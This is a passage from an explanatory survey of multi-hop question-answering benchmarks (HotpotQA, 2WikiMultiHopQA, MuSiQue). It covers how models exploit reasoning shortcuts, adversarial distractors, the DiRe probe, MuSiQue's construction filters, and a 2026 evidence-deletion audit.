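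Adding more distractors did not solve the problem either. Min and colleagues gave the single-passage model 500 retrieved passages plus the two gold ones, and it still scored 53.12. Given only the retrieved passages, it scored 39.12, because tf-idf often fails to retrieve the gold ones.

Jiang and Bansal wrote new passages instead of searching for them. One of their examples turns on the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a reader can skip Warrier altogether. Their program, AddDoc, builds a fake passage in four steps:

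1. It copies the gold passage that contains the answer, here the one on Tata Consultancy Services.
2. It replaces the answer with a similar word, so that Mumbai becomes Delhi.
3. It replaces the title with one drawn at random from the dataset. The copy now describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", an Indian technology company with its headquarters in Delhi.
4. It adds a genuine passage with the title "Valencia Street Circuit", so that a model cannot spot fakes by looking for titles that appear only once.

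Each new passage replaces an old distractor. Without step 3, the context would give Tata Consultancy Services two different headquarters. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered questions by hand and found none in which a fake passage contradicted the real answer.

The experiment covered four models, each tested with up to four fake passages for every gold passage that contained the answer. The "two-hop" models have an extra component that identifies which part of the question to address first, and they are also trained to find the bridge entity. Scores are exact match.

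| Model | Normal passages | With fake passages | With fake passages, after training on some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, also trained on supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop, also trained on supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

When Jiang and Bansal added fake passages to HotpotQA questions, a baseline model lost more than a third of its score. On questions it had answered correctly before the change and got wrong afterwards, 96.3% of its new answers overlapped a fake passage. Training the baseline on supporting facts reduced the drop from about 16 points to 9, which suggests that HotpotQA's evidence annotations do make a model more likely to use the first hop.

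The recovery in the last column is harder to interpret than Min and colleagues' result. These models can read all the passages together, so they may have learned from adversarial training to chain, or they may have learned to recognize the fake passages, which can contain details unusual for Wikipedia, such as a technology company with the name of a racing circuit. The single-passage model also recovered, and it cannot have done so by chaining, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

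### Disconnected reasoning

These tests all depend on a particular weak model or a particular kind of fake text. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) wanted a test that works for any model on any dataset with marked evidence. They define disconnected reasoning (DiRe) as reaching the answer by processing each piece of evidence separately and then merging the outputs.

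The test for the DiRe condition divides a question's gold passages into two non-empty parts. The model answers the question twice, each time with a different part removed from the full set of passages, and gives a confidence score with each answer. It meets the condition on that question if, for at least one way of dividing the gold passages, the answer with the higher confidence is correct.

Suppose the question is which country became independent when the cold war started. One gold passage dates the start of the cold war to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to the same year. No other passage mentions a country becoming independent. With two gold passages there is only one way to split them, and the test might go like this (the confidence scores are made up):

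1. Remove the cold war passage. The model finds one newly independent country and answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8.
2. Remove the India passage. The model has no good candidate and names some other country with a confidence of 0.3.
3. The first answer has the higher confidence, and it is correct.

The model never had both dates available, so it cannot have compared them. If a distractor had mentioned Ghana's independence in 1957, the model would have had two candidates in step 1 and no way to choose between them.

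There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split *n* gold passages into two groups, so a three-hop question has three possible splits. Only one split has to work for the condition to be met, because a model might chain two of the hops and skip the third.

Running this test over a whole dataset is the DiRe probe. To get a model's DiRe score, Trivedi and colleagues compare two F1 scores on each question, one for its answer with all the passages and one for the merged answer from the split passages. They take the lower of the two and average over all questions:

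DiRe score = average of min(F1 with all passages, F1 from split passages)

Taking the minimum excludes lucky merged answers to questions the model normally gets wrong. They subtract the DiRe score from the ordinary F1 and credit the remainder to combining facts.

They applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read all ten HotpotQA passages at once. Its F1 was 71.9, of which only about 17.5 points came from combining facts. Their version of HotpotQA's baseline, a much simpler network, had an F1 of 60.2 but got about as many points from combining facts. So nearly all of XLNet's gain over the baseline came from better disconnected reasoning. To check the probe, they also ran it on a version of XLNet that reads one passage at a time. That version scored almost the same on the probe as on the normal dataset, as it should, because it can't combine facts across passages.

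A model can also find much of the evidence without chaining it. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the split passages, so it never saw both gold passages together, yet it identified the gold passages with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A high joint F1 is therefore weaker evidence of chaining than its strictness suggests.

The 17.5 also needs careful interpretation, because the probe counts a question as disconnected whenever the model *can* answer it correctly from the split passages. A model that chains when it has both passages, and guesses well when one is missing, would get the same score as one that always guesses. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe also unfairly penalises a model that has already learned the missing fact in training, even if it connects the facts correctly. This was a modest worry in 2020, but it is a serious one for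 today's models, which have learned much of Wikipedia. The opposite error looks less likely. A model might fail the probe merely because it is not used to contexts with a gold passage missing, but briefly training XLNet on 1% or 5% of the probe data hardly changed the results.

### Pairing sufficient with insufficient evidence

Their remedy starts from something a disconnected reasoner cannot easily notice. If the cold war passage is missing, a model that chains should find that it can no longer answer, while a model that just looks for a newly independent country will carry on as before. Trivedi and colleagues therefore turn every question into three, and call the resulting test contrastive support sufficiency:

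- the passages without the first gold passage, which are insufficient;
- the passages without the second gold passage, also insufficient;
- the passages without one randomly chosen distractor, which are sufficient.

The third version leaves out a distractor so that the model cannot infer the label from the number of passages. The model must judge whether the evidence in each version is sufficient, and it gets credit for its answer only if all three judgements are right. A model that always replies "sufficient" therefore scores zero.

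To measure how well a model can score on a dataset without chaining the evidence, Trivedi and colleagues train a strong model on the split passages themselves. XLNet trained this way reached 59.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 40.7 on the transformed version. The XLNet that reads one passage at a time scored 67.4 on the original and 44.1 on the transformed version.

A score of 40.7 still leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. A model that can recognise each kind of gold passage by itself can judge sufficiency by checking for the two separately. But the transformation worked better than AddDoc's fake passages. On the combined score for answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning scored 47 F1 on the AddDoc version of HotpotQA, 36 on the transformed version, and 33 with both changes applied.

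Trivedi and colleagues also checked whether the test's design could explain the drop in scores. The "insufficient" label would be wrong if a distractor supplied the missing fact, but crowdworkers found this in only 2 of 115 questions. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that such errors would lower a human's exact-match score by about 6 points, whereas XLNet's fell by about 18. They also made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each, and required correct answers on all of them. Scores barely moved, so having to be right three times does not explain the drop. They later designed MuSiQue to limit disconnected reasoning, and its DiRe score is much lower than HotpotQA's.

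### Can cheat or does cheat?

The single-passage and single-sentence models prove that a system can score well on HotpotQA without chaining, but not that any other system scores well for that reason. A model that reads all ten passages may have followed the evidence from the reserve to the bonobo, or it may have picked the only animal, and its answer would be the same either way.

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer ...?*, split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into their single-hop parts, checked the results by hand, and tested three leading systems on both the parts and the whole questions. One question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. The systems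 each got at least one part wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they had answered correctly. Counting near matches as correct lowers this to between 38% and 49%.

Shortcuts cannot explain all of these failures. The second part of a question names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question, so a model that skips the first hop should still get it right. But even when near matches counted as correct, the systems missed the second part in 14% to 26% of the questions they had answered correctly. They had trained on long questions, which may have made them worse at short ones. The test therefore probably exaggerates how often they used shortcuts, though the most common failure in all three systems was missing only the first part, as a model that skips the first hop would.

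Some of the 2019 and 2020 results do not hold for large language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) reran several of the tests on models that are now also outdated. AddDoc's fake passages no longer lowered scores. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them. When it answered Tang and colleagues' full questions correctly, it answered at least one of their parts wrongly about a fifth of the time, compared with about half for the older systems. But it still scored 44.2 with the bridge passage removed, compared with 68.7 on the ordinary questions. Bhuiya and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts in HotpotQA, although the model could have answered some questions from memory. Type matching also persists. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) describe a language model that correctly named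 the county of a racing driver's birthplace from a passage that mentioned a county, but then could not name the birthplace itself.

Bhuiya and colleagues did find distractors that hurt language models. They changed a detail in one part of a question and had GPT-4 write passages for a complete false chain. For a question about how many people fit in the arena where an ice hockey team played its home games, the false chain uses an arena where the team held its *playoff* games and leads to a different capacity. With such passages in the context, GPT-3.5's F1 score fell from 77.2 to 52.7.

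That drop shows that the false chains confused GPT-3.5, but not that a correct answer requires every hop. Newer models have recovered most of the lost accuracy. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three 2026 models on 300 of these questions, and the models averaged 87.8% correct. When Tao and colleagues removed one gold passage but kept the false chains, the models still answered nearly half of the questions correctly.

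## How does MuSiQue try to rule out shortcuts?

For HotpotQA, people wrote questions that were meant to need two passages, but other researchers later found that many need only one. For MuSiQue ("Multihop Questions via Single-hop Question Composition"), Trivedi and colleagues instead started with single-hop questions from existing datasets. They joined those that fit together and used trained models to discard combinations that could be answered without connecting the hops. People then wrote the final wording. The dataset has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

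### When does skipping hops pay off?

MuSiQue's design starts from a probability argument. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability *p* once it has the answers to the earlier hops, and that the hops succeed or fail independently. If the model works through all *k* hops, it gets the final answer right with probability at most *p*ᵏ. It can also try to answer the last hop alone, without knowing the bridge entity, and its probability *r* of succeeding this way does not depend on *k*.

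If *p* is 0.9, working through the chain succeeds with probability 0.9² = 0.81 on a two-hop question and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 on a four-hop question. If *r* is 0.7, chaining still works better than skipping on two-hop questions, but skipping works better on four-hop questions, so training on those would reward a model for learning the shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want *r* to be below *p*ᵏ, and preferably far below *p*. Longer questions aren't automatically better tests, because they need a smaller *r* to be useful.

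This requirement rewards chaining, but a right answer still doesn't prove that a model chained. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.6, chaining is more accurate at every length in MuSiQue, yet a model that never chains still gets 60% of the questions right. Right answers would be good evidence of chaining only if *r* were close to zero. The requirement is also easy to meet for a strong model. At *p* = 0.99, *p*⁴ is 0.96, so chaining is more accurate for almost any *r*.

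### The MuSiQue condition

The size of *r* depends on the wording of the question and on the passages, as the bonobo question showed. Trivedi and colleagues illustrate a small *r* with a question about which novel a certain author is best known for. The passages mention three novels that could be the answer, and choosing between them requires knowing the author.

To turn this into a test, they treat a question as a set of hops *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, with an arrow from *q*ⱼ to *q*ᵢ wherever hop *q*ᵢ needs the answer *a*ⱼ. Let *M* be a strong trained model, *C* the supplied passages, ∅ the absence of any passages, and *q*ᵢ∖*a*ⱼ the hop *q*ᵢ with the mention of *a*ⱼ blanked out. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if

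*M*(*q*ᵢ∖*a*ⱼ ; *C*) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every arrow from *q*ⱼ to *q*ᵢ, and

*M*(*q*ᵢ ; ∅) ≠ *a*ᵢ for every hop *q*ᵢ.

*M* must fail on each hop when the earlier answer is removed from the question, which blocks skipped hops. It must also fail on each hop without any passages, which blocks answers from memory. For the Namibia question, *M* must not answer "Pohamba" when given the 20 passages and the question "Who succeeded ___?" Without any passages, it must also fail on "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"

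Both requirements depend on *M*, so a question can meet the condition for one model and violate it for another that is better at reading comprehension or has learned more facts.

### Joining single-hop questions

MuSiQue builds its questions by joining single-hop questions from five English datasets based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. Each single-hop question comes with a paragraph and an answer. Errors accumulate when questions are joined. If 5% of single-hop questions were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain at least one fault. MuSiQue therefore had five trained models answer every single-hop question, and dropped those for which no model produced even one correct word. It also dropped questions whose answer was missing from the paragraph and questions whose paragraph had fewer than 20 words (too easy) or more than 300 (too long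 for the models of the time, which had to read 20 paragraphs per question).

The team then searched for pairs of questions that share a bridge entity. The answer to the first question had to be a named entity mentioned in the second, the final answer could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to come from different paragraphs. Because two people can share a name, the team used three automatic checks. An entity tagger had to assign both mentions the same type, a Wikipedia search had to return the same top result for both, and an entity-linking model had to link them to the same entity.

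The third step is the disconnection filter, which applies the MuSiQue condition to the pairs. For *M*, the team used Longformer-Large, a language model from 2020 that can read long texts. It trained two copies from different random starting points and rotated the data so that each copy answered only questions it had not seen. The two hops of a pair faced different tests:

- The models answered the opening hop with no passage at all. The team kept it if their average F1 was below 0.5.
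- The models answered the final hop with the bridge entity blanked out. They saw the gold passage and nine distractors, and had to name the supporting passage as well as the answer. The team kept the hop if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25. It also kept the hop if the average answer F1 was at most 0.75 and the average F1 for the supporting passage was below 1.

About 74.5% of the opening questions passed, but only 26.5% of the final ones did. So even among pairs that looked suitable, a model could usually answer the final question without the bridge entity. The 26.5% is close to the 27 in 100 HotpotQA bridge questions that Min and colleagues judged to need both hops, although the two figures were measured very differently.

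The thresholds can let some shortcuts through. If one copy of Longformer answers a blanked question perfectly and the other gets it wrong, the average is 0.5, and the question stays in the dataset if either copy made a mistake about the supporting passage. Trivedi and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at sample predictions and describe them as a trade-off between fewer shortcuts and a larger dataset. They did not run the no-passage test on final hops, reasoning that the blanking test already removes some of the same questions. A model that remembers who succeeded Sam Nujoma can therefore skip the second passage, though it still has to work out that the question is about Nujoma.

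### Longer graphs and separate splits

Each surviving pair becomes a directed link in a large network of single-hop questions. MuSiQue builds its longer questions from pieces of this network, which come in six shapes.

| Shape | What the question asks | Answers along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops in a row | Who succeeded Namibia's first president | Sam Nujoma → Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Three in a row | The currency used where Billy Giles died | Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling |
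| Two separate hops lead to a third | When the company behind the word "McDonaldization" first opened in Horndean's country | McDonald's and England → 1974 |
| Four in a row | When Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of a woman known for a court style died | Marie Antoinette → Maria Theresa → Vienna → 1805 |
| Two separate hops lead to a third, which leads to a fourth | How many Germans live in a former colony, described by its continent and its ruler | South America and Portugal → Brazil → 5 million |
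| A chain of two and a separate hop lead to a fourth | When the captors of Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg | Saint Martin → Caribbean, and French → 1625 |

To keep the questions varied, MuSiQue uses each bridge entity in at most 25 multi-hop questions and each single-hop question in at most 100. It also excludes any question that forms part of a longer one.

If a single-hop question such as "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" occurs in several multi-hop questions, a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, letting a model memorise the answer. MuSiQue therefore splits the data so that no training question shares a single-hop question, an answer to any hop or a gold passage with a development or test question. It applies a looser standard to overlap between the development and test sets.

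| | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

Two-hop questions make up 72% of the training set but only about half of the test set, so models train on relatively few long chains.

### Distractors and human wording

To find distractors, the team joined a question's single-hop parts, deleted the intermediate answers, and searched with the resulting text. For the Namibia question, the search would look for passages about first presidents and successors but would not include the name Nujoma. Unlike the searches behind HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, this one covered only the gold passages of the single-hop questions that survived the first cleaning step. Each distractor is therefore a passage that someone wrote a question about, so a model has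 few ways to recognise the gold passages by their general character.

People were involved only from this point. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the single-hop questions, their passages and the links between them. They first checked that each linked pair of names referred to the same thing, and confirmed this 92% of the time. If any pair failed, the team discarded the question. Otherwise, the worker wrote one natural question that used every hop and had the same answer as the last hop. The team chose 17 workers after a trial with 100 and paid them 25 cents for a two-hop question, 40 for three hops and 60 for four. It also read samples of each worker's questions after each of nine batches. MuSiQue's writers chose only how to phrase each question, so they had less chance to introduce shortcuts than HotpotQA's writers, who also chose what to ask.

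### Unanswerable twins

The last step doubles the dataset by adding an unanswerable version of each question. The team picks one hop at random and builds a second set of 20 passages, none of which contains the answer to that hop. If the chosen hop is the first one in the Namibia question, no passage mentions Sam Nujoma, so a reader who follows the chain can't complete it. MuSiQue-Ans contains only the original questions, and MuSiQue-Full adds the unanswerable versions.

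The idea extends the contrastive test that Trivedi and colleagues applied to HotpotQA. That test used the dataset's annotations to decide which passages to delete. MuSiQue gives the answer to each hop of a question, so the team can instead exclude any passage that contains the relevant answer, even if it wasn't marked as gold. One of the researchers judged 50 samples by hand and agreed with the "answerable" or "unanswerable" label on 45.

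As in the earlier test, a system gets credit for its answer only if it judges every version correctly. On the test set, the best system fell from 52.3 F1 on MuSiQue-Ans to 34.8 on MuSiQue-Full, and a model that sees a single passage fell from 35.7 to 2.3. The single-passage model's fall is weak evidence that MuSiQue-Full rules out shortcuts, since a model with one passage can hardly tell whether the other 19 complete the chain. On the contrastive version of HotpotQA, a model that read all the passages one at a time had still scored 44.1. The paper does not report how well such a model would do on MuSiQue-Full.

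### How much is left for shortcuts?

To compare the three datasets, Trivedi and colleagues trained the same types of model on about 20,000 questions from each. They also had the same crowdworkers answer 125 questions from each, through the same interface. One part of the one-passage model picks the passage most likely to contain the answer, and the other part answers from that passage alone. The last row gives the DiRe score, the F1 that a model can reach while handling the gold passages separately.

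| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (most common of three answers) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| One passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passages without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without the passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Every restricted model does much worse on MuSiQue. The 50.1 for 2WikiMultiHopQA stands out in the table because that model never sees the question. It also identified the gold passages with an F1 of 92.0, compared with 67.6 on HotpotQA and 0.0 on MuSiQue. One likely reason is that the rules for constructing most 2WikiMultiHopQA questions require one gold passage to name the subject of another, so a model can spot which passages belong together.

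Models also trail people by far more on MuSiQue. The best model of 2021 was 28 points behind people there, compared with 10 points on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

The DiRe scores are less favorable to MuSiQue when compared with the ordinary scores of the model that produced them. That model, which selects a few passages and then answers from them, had an F1 of 74.9 on HotpotQA, 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue. Disconnected reasoning could therefore account for about 92% of its score on HotpotQA and about 80% on each of the other two. By this measure, MuSiQue was no better than 2WikiMultiHopQA at making that model chain its reasoning, but it did lower the score that a disconnected reasoner can reach. A model can score 65 on HotpotQA without any chaining, while no shortcut tested reached 65 on MuSiQue.

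The results by length fit the *p*ᵏ argument surprisingly well. One system, which splits the question into hops and answers them in turn, had F1 scores of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If we treat F1 as a probability, *p* is nearly constant, at 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73. Another model reads all 20 passages at once and scores about 42 whatever the length, as *r* would, which puts it about 14 points ahead on four-hop questions. Its flat score doesn't prove that it skips hops, since longer questions also contain more clues. But for models of that generation, explicit chaining did worse on the longest questions, which MuSiQue was meant to prevent.

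Giving the step-by-step system the correct split of each question raised its F1 by 9.4 points but still left it well below human performance, so bad splitting explained only part of the gap.

### Which steps of the construction matter?

Trivedi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset twice, once without the disconnection filter and once with a random split instead of the separated one. They kept the training sets the same size. The unfiltered pairs had no human-written questions, so the researchers generated questions for them with a language model trained on MuSiQue's questions.

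| Answer F1 | One passage | Passages without the question | All passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the disconnection filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| With a random split | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

The filter lowers scores overall. More usefully, it gives a model that reads every passage a 10-point lead over the one-passage model, which scores almost as well without the filter.

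The random split has an even larger effect. A model that never sees the question gets 69.5, probably because it has learned in training which passages tend to be gold and which phrase in each is the answer. MuSiQue builds its questions from reusable parts, so they all draw on only 7,676 gold passages and 4,132 distinct final answers, an average of six questions per answer. Researchers who set aside a random tenth of the training questions as their own test set will recreate this problem, because the separation holds only between the training set and the official development and test sets.

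The team also varied the number and source of the distractors. The last column shows how well a model picks out the gold passages without seeing the question.

| Distractors | One passage | All passages | Gold passages found without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all of Wikipedia, 10 passages in total | 42.5 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| From other questions' gold passages, 10 in total | 28.0 | 54.1 | 34.6 |
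| From all of Wikipedia, 20 in total | 41.7 | 50.3 | 66.4 |
| From other questions' gold passages, 20 in total | 32.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 |

Changing the source of the distractors lowers the one-passage model's score by 10 to 14 points. When the distractors are other gold passages, going from 10 passages to 20 raises its score from 28.0 to 32.0. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that using 20 passages makes the dataset both harder and less open to shortcuts, but the table supports this only for the other two models. Min and colleagues found something similar with HotpotQA, where adding 500 passages did not stop their single-passage model from answering questions.

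### Models that know more than the filter did

The filter did not make every question meet the condition, even for the models of the time. Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset and ran the filter again on the development set. It would have kept 79.0% of the final hops, up from 26.5%, and 87.7% of the opening hops, up from 74.5%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, roughly three in ten two-hop questions break the condition on at least one hop.

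A small manual check gave similar results. In *Making Long-Context Language Models Better Multi-Hop Reasoners* (2024), one annotator examined 100 examples from a dataset derived from MuSiQue and found that 9 could be solved by matching keywords. The examples included worked solutions with correct final answers, but 19 of these solutions had faulty reasoning, usually a missing step. The reasoning was faulty in 12% of the two-hop solutions and 39% of the three-hop ones. Correct answers often came without a complete written chain of reasoning, though the model may have done the missing steps internally.

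The larger problem is that newer models can answer some questions from memory. In 2021, the question-only model, BART-large, scored 4.6 on MuSiQue. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on breaking questions into searches, tested newer models on 1,000 MuSiQue questions without passages. GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 F1 and GPT-5 scored 37.6. Although GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, it outscored the 2021 one-passage model and matched the DiRe score that had served as evidence of MuSiQue's resistance to shortcuts. The closed-book baseline in *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) reached 45.6. When GPT-5 broke questions into smaller searches, it also often filled in bridge entities that the search had never returned.

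A question that GPT-5 can answer from memory violates the MuSiQue condition if GPT-5 takes the place of *M*. Separating the training and test sets does not prevent this, because the facts come from Wikipedia, which is part of language models' training data. The filter would have to run again for each new generation of models, and each run would leave fewer questions. A model that answers from memory may still take every hop, for example by recalling Nujoma and then his successor. But either way it does not use the 20 passages. Tao and colleagues found that when current models answer a MuSiQue question correctly, they usually still do so after a gold passage is removed.

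### Difficulty or noise?

People scored lower on MuSiQue (78.0) than on HotpotQA (84.5) or 2WikiMultiHopQA (83.2), but with 125 questions per dataset, chance could produce a gap of that size. Counting only the best of three answers to each question brings the scores much closer, to 88.6 for MuSiQue, 91.8 for HotpotQA and 89.0 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. These figures may be a little high, because the team kept only the 7 of 15 workers who scored above 75 on every dataset in a trial. The workers' answers to MuSiQue questions also matched one another (84.1) better than they matched the reference answers (78.0). Agreement between workers is easier to achieve, because an answer can match either of two others, but errors in the reference answers would also produce this gap.

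Some of MuSiQue's reference answers are probably wrong. A filter that keeps questions the models failed to answer will also tend to keep questions with faulty reference answers, since a model can't match those. The first cleaning step reduces this problem, but a question passes if just one of five models matches a single word of the reference answer.

Direct checks have since found such faults. Tao and colleagues sampled 80 MuSiQue questions and inspected those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly. Seven, or 9% of the sample, were defective. This is probably an underestimate, because they did not inspect faulty questions that three or more models happened to get "right". One defective question asks what county Bancroft's county borders, although it borders several. Another asks when three carmakers opened American plants. The models answered "early 1980s", but the reference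 answer is "1981". A third asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is correct, but the reference answer is his brother. The rule that a final answer must not appear in the opening question causes this kind of error, because it excludes the most obvious answer.

Some gold passages do not contain the fact they are meant to supply. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, ran a question-answering system with a search tool on the development set and had a language model judge whether the passages it found contained the fact needed for each hop. In 27% of 6,401 hops, the system had the gold passage but the judge could not find the fact. A stricter count, which considers only the search for that hop, gives about 9%, compared with about 3% for HotpotQA bridge questions. In one example, the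 hop asks for a character's name and the gold passage does not give it.

In 12 of its 16 disagreements with human markers, the judge labelled a question "not answerable" when the human didn't, so the true rates of unanswerable questions are somewhat lower. A plausible source of these questions is T-REx, which aligns Wikipedia text with database facts automatically and can produce mismatches like the Rakel Dink question in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

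Ambiguity is harder to measure. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, asked four language models whether MuSiQue questions were ambiguous and counted only unanimous verdicts. The models flagged 9,544 of about 24,800 questions (38%) because a name or term could refer to more than one thing, but most of these did not yield two different answers supported by Wikipedia. After further checks, 2,209 questions, or about 9% of the dataset, remained across all three types of ambiguity they examined. Some of these may still be clear to a reader of the 20 passages, which may support only one interpretation. Questions flagged as ambiguous averaged 2.44 hops and unflagged ones 2.07, as one would expect if each extra hop adds a name or phrase that a reader can misread. So part of the fall in scores on longer questions may come from their wording.

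These flaws don't explain the 28-point gap between people and the best model of 2021, because both answered the same questions. They matter more when scores are high. In Tao and colleagues' tests, three 2026 models answered between 86% and 89% of 790 MuSiQue questions correctly, and the faulty questions alone could account for differences that small.

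## Do current models need every step to answer correctly?

Current models usually don't need every step to answer questions in these three datasets correctly. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues published an audit in which three recent models received the questions with their passages and answered 81% to 89% correctly. When the team deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, most of the correct answers stayed correct. But the models can follow a chain of hops, since they still answered most of the MuSiQue questions after the team rebuilt them so that skipping a hop rarely worked.

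### Deleting one piece of evidence at a time

The audit puts each question to a model under three conditions. In the full condition, the model sees all the passages. In the drop-one condition, it sees the same passages minus the evidence for one hop. The team repeats this for every hop, so a three-hop question has three drop-one versions. Each deletion removes a whole gold passage in MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences of one gold passage in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

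A model might also fail after a deletion just because its input has changed. The control condition tests for this by deleting background text of about the same length from outside the gold passages. On MuSiQue, the two deletions differ in length by at most five tokens (word pieces) or 5%, whichever is larger.

The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) summarises the result. It takes the questions that a model answers correctly in the full condition and measures how often deleting one piece of intended evidence makes the answer wrong:

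BNR = (1 / |*I*⁺|) × Σᵢ [ (1 / |*H*ᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ) ]

Here *I*⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full context, and *H*ᵢ is the set of hops in question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without the evidence for hop *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. Three invented questions show how this works.

| Question | Hops | Answer with full context | Deletions that made it wrong | Score |
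|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the founder of the Larkfield Museum born? | 2 | Right | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| What is the currency of the country where the mother of the Orrin Bridge's designer was born? | 4 | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Who edited the *Tidewater Review* after the author of *Salt Roads*? | 2 | Wrong | not counted | none |

The BNR is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 62.5%. Pooling the six deletions would give 3/6 = 50%, because the four-hop question would then count twice as much as the two-hop one. The model got the third question wrong before any deletion, so that question is excluded. Because BNR covers only the questions a model gets right, it should be read alongside accuracy.

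### Accuracy and BNR on the three datasets

The panel was DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. These 2026 models were not the strongest of that year, since several others scored far higher on the same paper's long-context test. The panel answered 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other two datasets. A judge model graded the answers and counted partly correct ones as wrong. The table gives the three models' average score in percent.

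| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, drop-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |

The three models had similar BNRs, ranging from 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue and from 15.6% to 17.2% on HotpotQA. Deleting irrelevant background text hardly changed accuracy, so the losses in the drop-one column come from the missing evidence. In this control, about 3% of the right answers on MuSiQue still became wrong, so a BNR of 3% would be little more than noise.

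On MuSiQue, the models answered 87.4% of the questions correctly, and deleting a gold passage made a right answer wrong only about one time in four. If every question had exactly one passage that the models needed, BNR would be 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop questions and 25% on four-hop questions, or about 41% for the mix in the audit. The measured BNR is lower, so on some questions the models must have answered correctly whichever gold passage was deleted, including the one containing the answer.

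Each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, so any question that depends on at least one of them counts as at least 0.5 in the average. With a BNR of 16.6%, at most a third of the right answers can have depended on either passage. For the rest, at least two thirds, the models could lose the evidence from either passage and still answer correctly. The shortcuts that researchers found in 2019 don't fully explain this, because a reader who finds the bonobo by looking for an animal still needs the sentence that gives its former name. Some of these answers probably came from memory, and others may have come from the sentences that the team left in the passage.

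The low figures don't mean that the models skipped most of the hops. As with the DiRe probe, a model that can answer without a passage may still use it when it is there. A BNR of 27.4% also doesn't mean that 27.4% of MuSiQue questions are truly multi-hop, because BNR averages over hops and depends on what the tested models know.

### What holds the measure down

Some questions have only two possible answers. If a model loses the evidence for "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?", it can still guess, and the audit's instructions, which ask for the answer and nothing else, encourage it to. Half of such guesses will be right, so these questions can't push BNR above 50% even if every piece of evidence is indispensable. If *b* is the share of questions with two possible answers, the highest BNR one can expect is

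(1 − *b*) × 100% + *b* × 50%

If half the questions have binary answers, a model that can only guess on those will score at most 50% + 25% = 75% on average. This is roughly the case in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up half of the dataset. About a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons, so the limit there is about 90%. Guessing matters little in MuSiQue, because its answers are mostly names, dates and numbers.

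Guessing can't explain the 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, however. If the models had guessed at random on binary questions after each deletion, those questions alone would have added 25 points to BNR. The measured figure is lower, so the models must have done better than chance on binary questions with part of the evidence gone. They could have remembered the missing date or used the remaining one, since a person who died at 95 probably lived longer than whoever the question compares them with.

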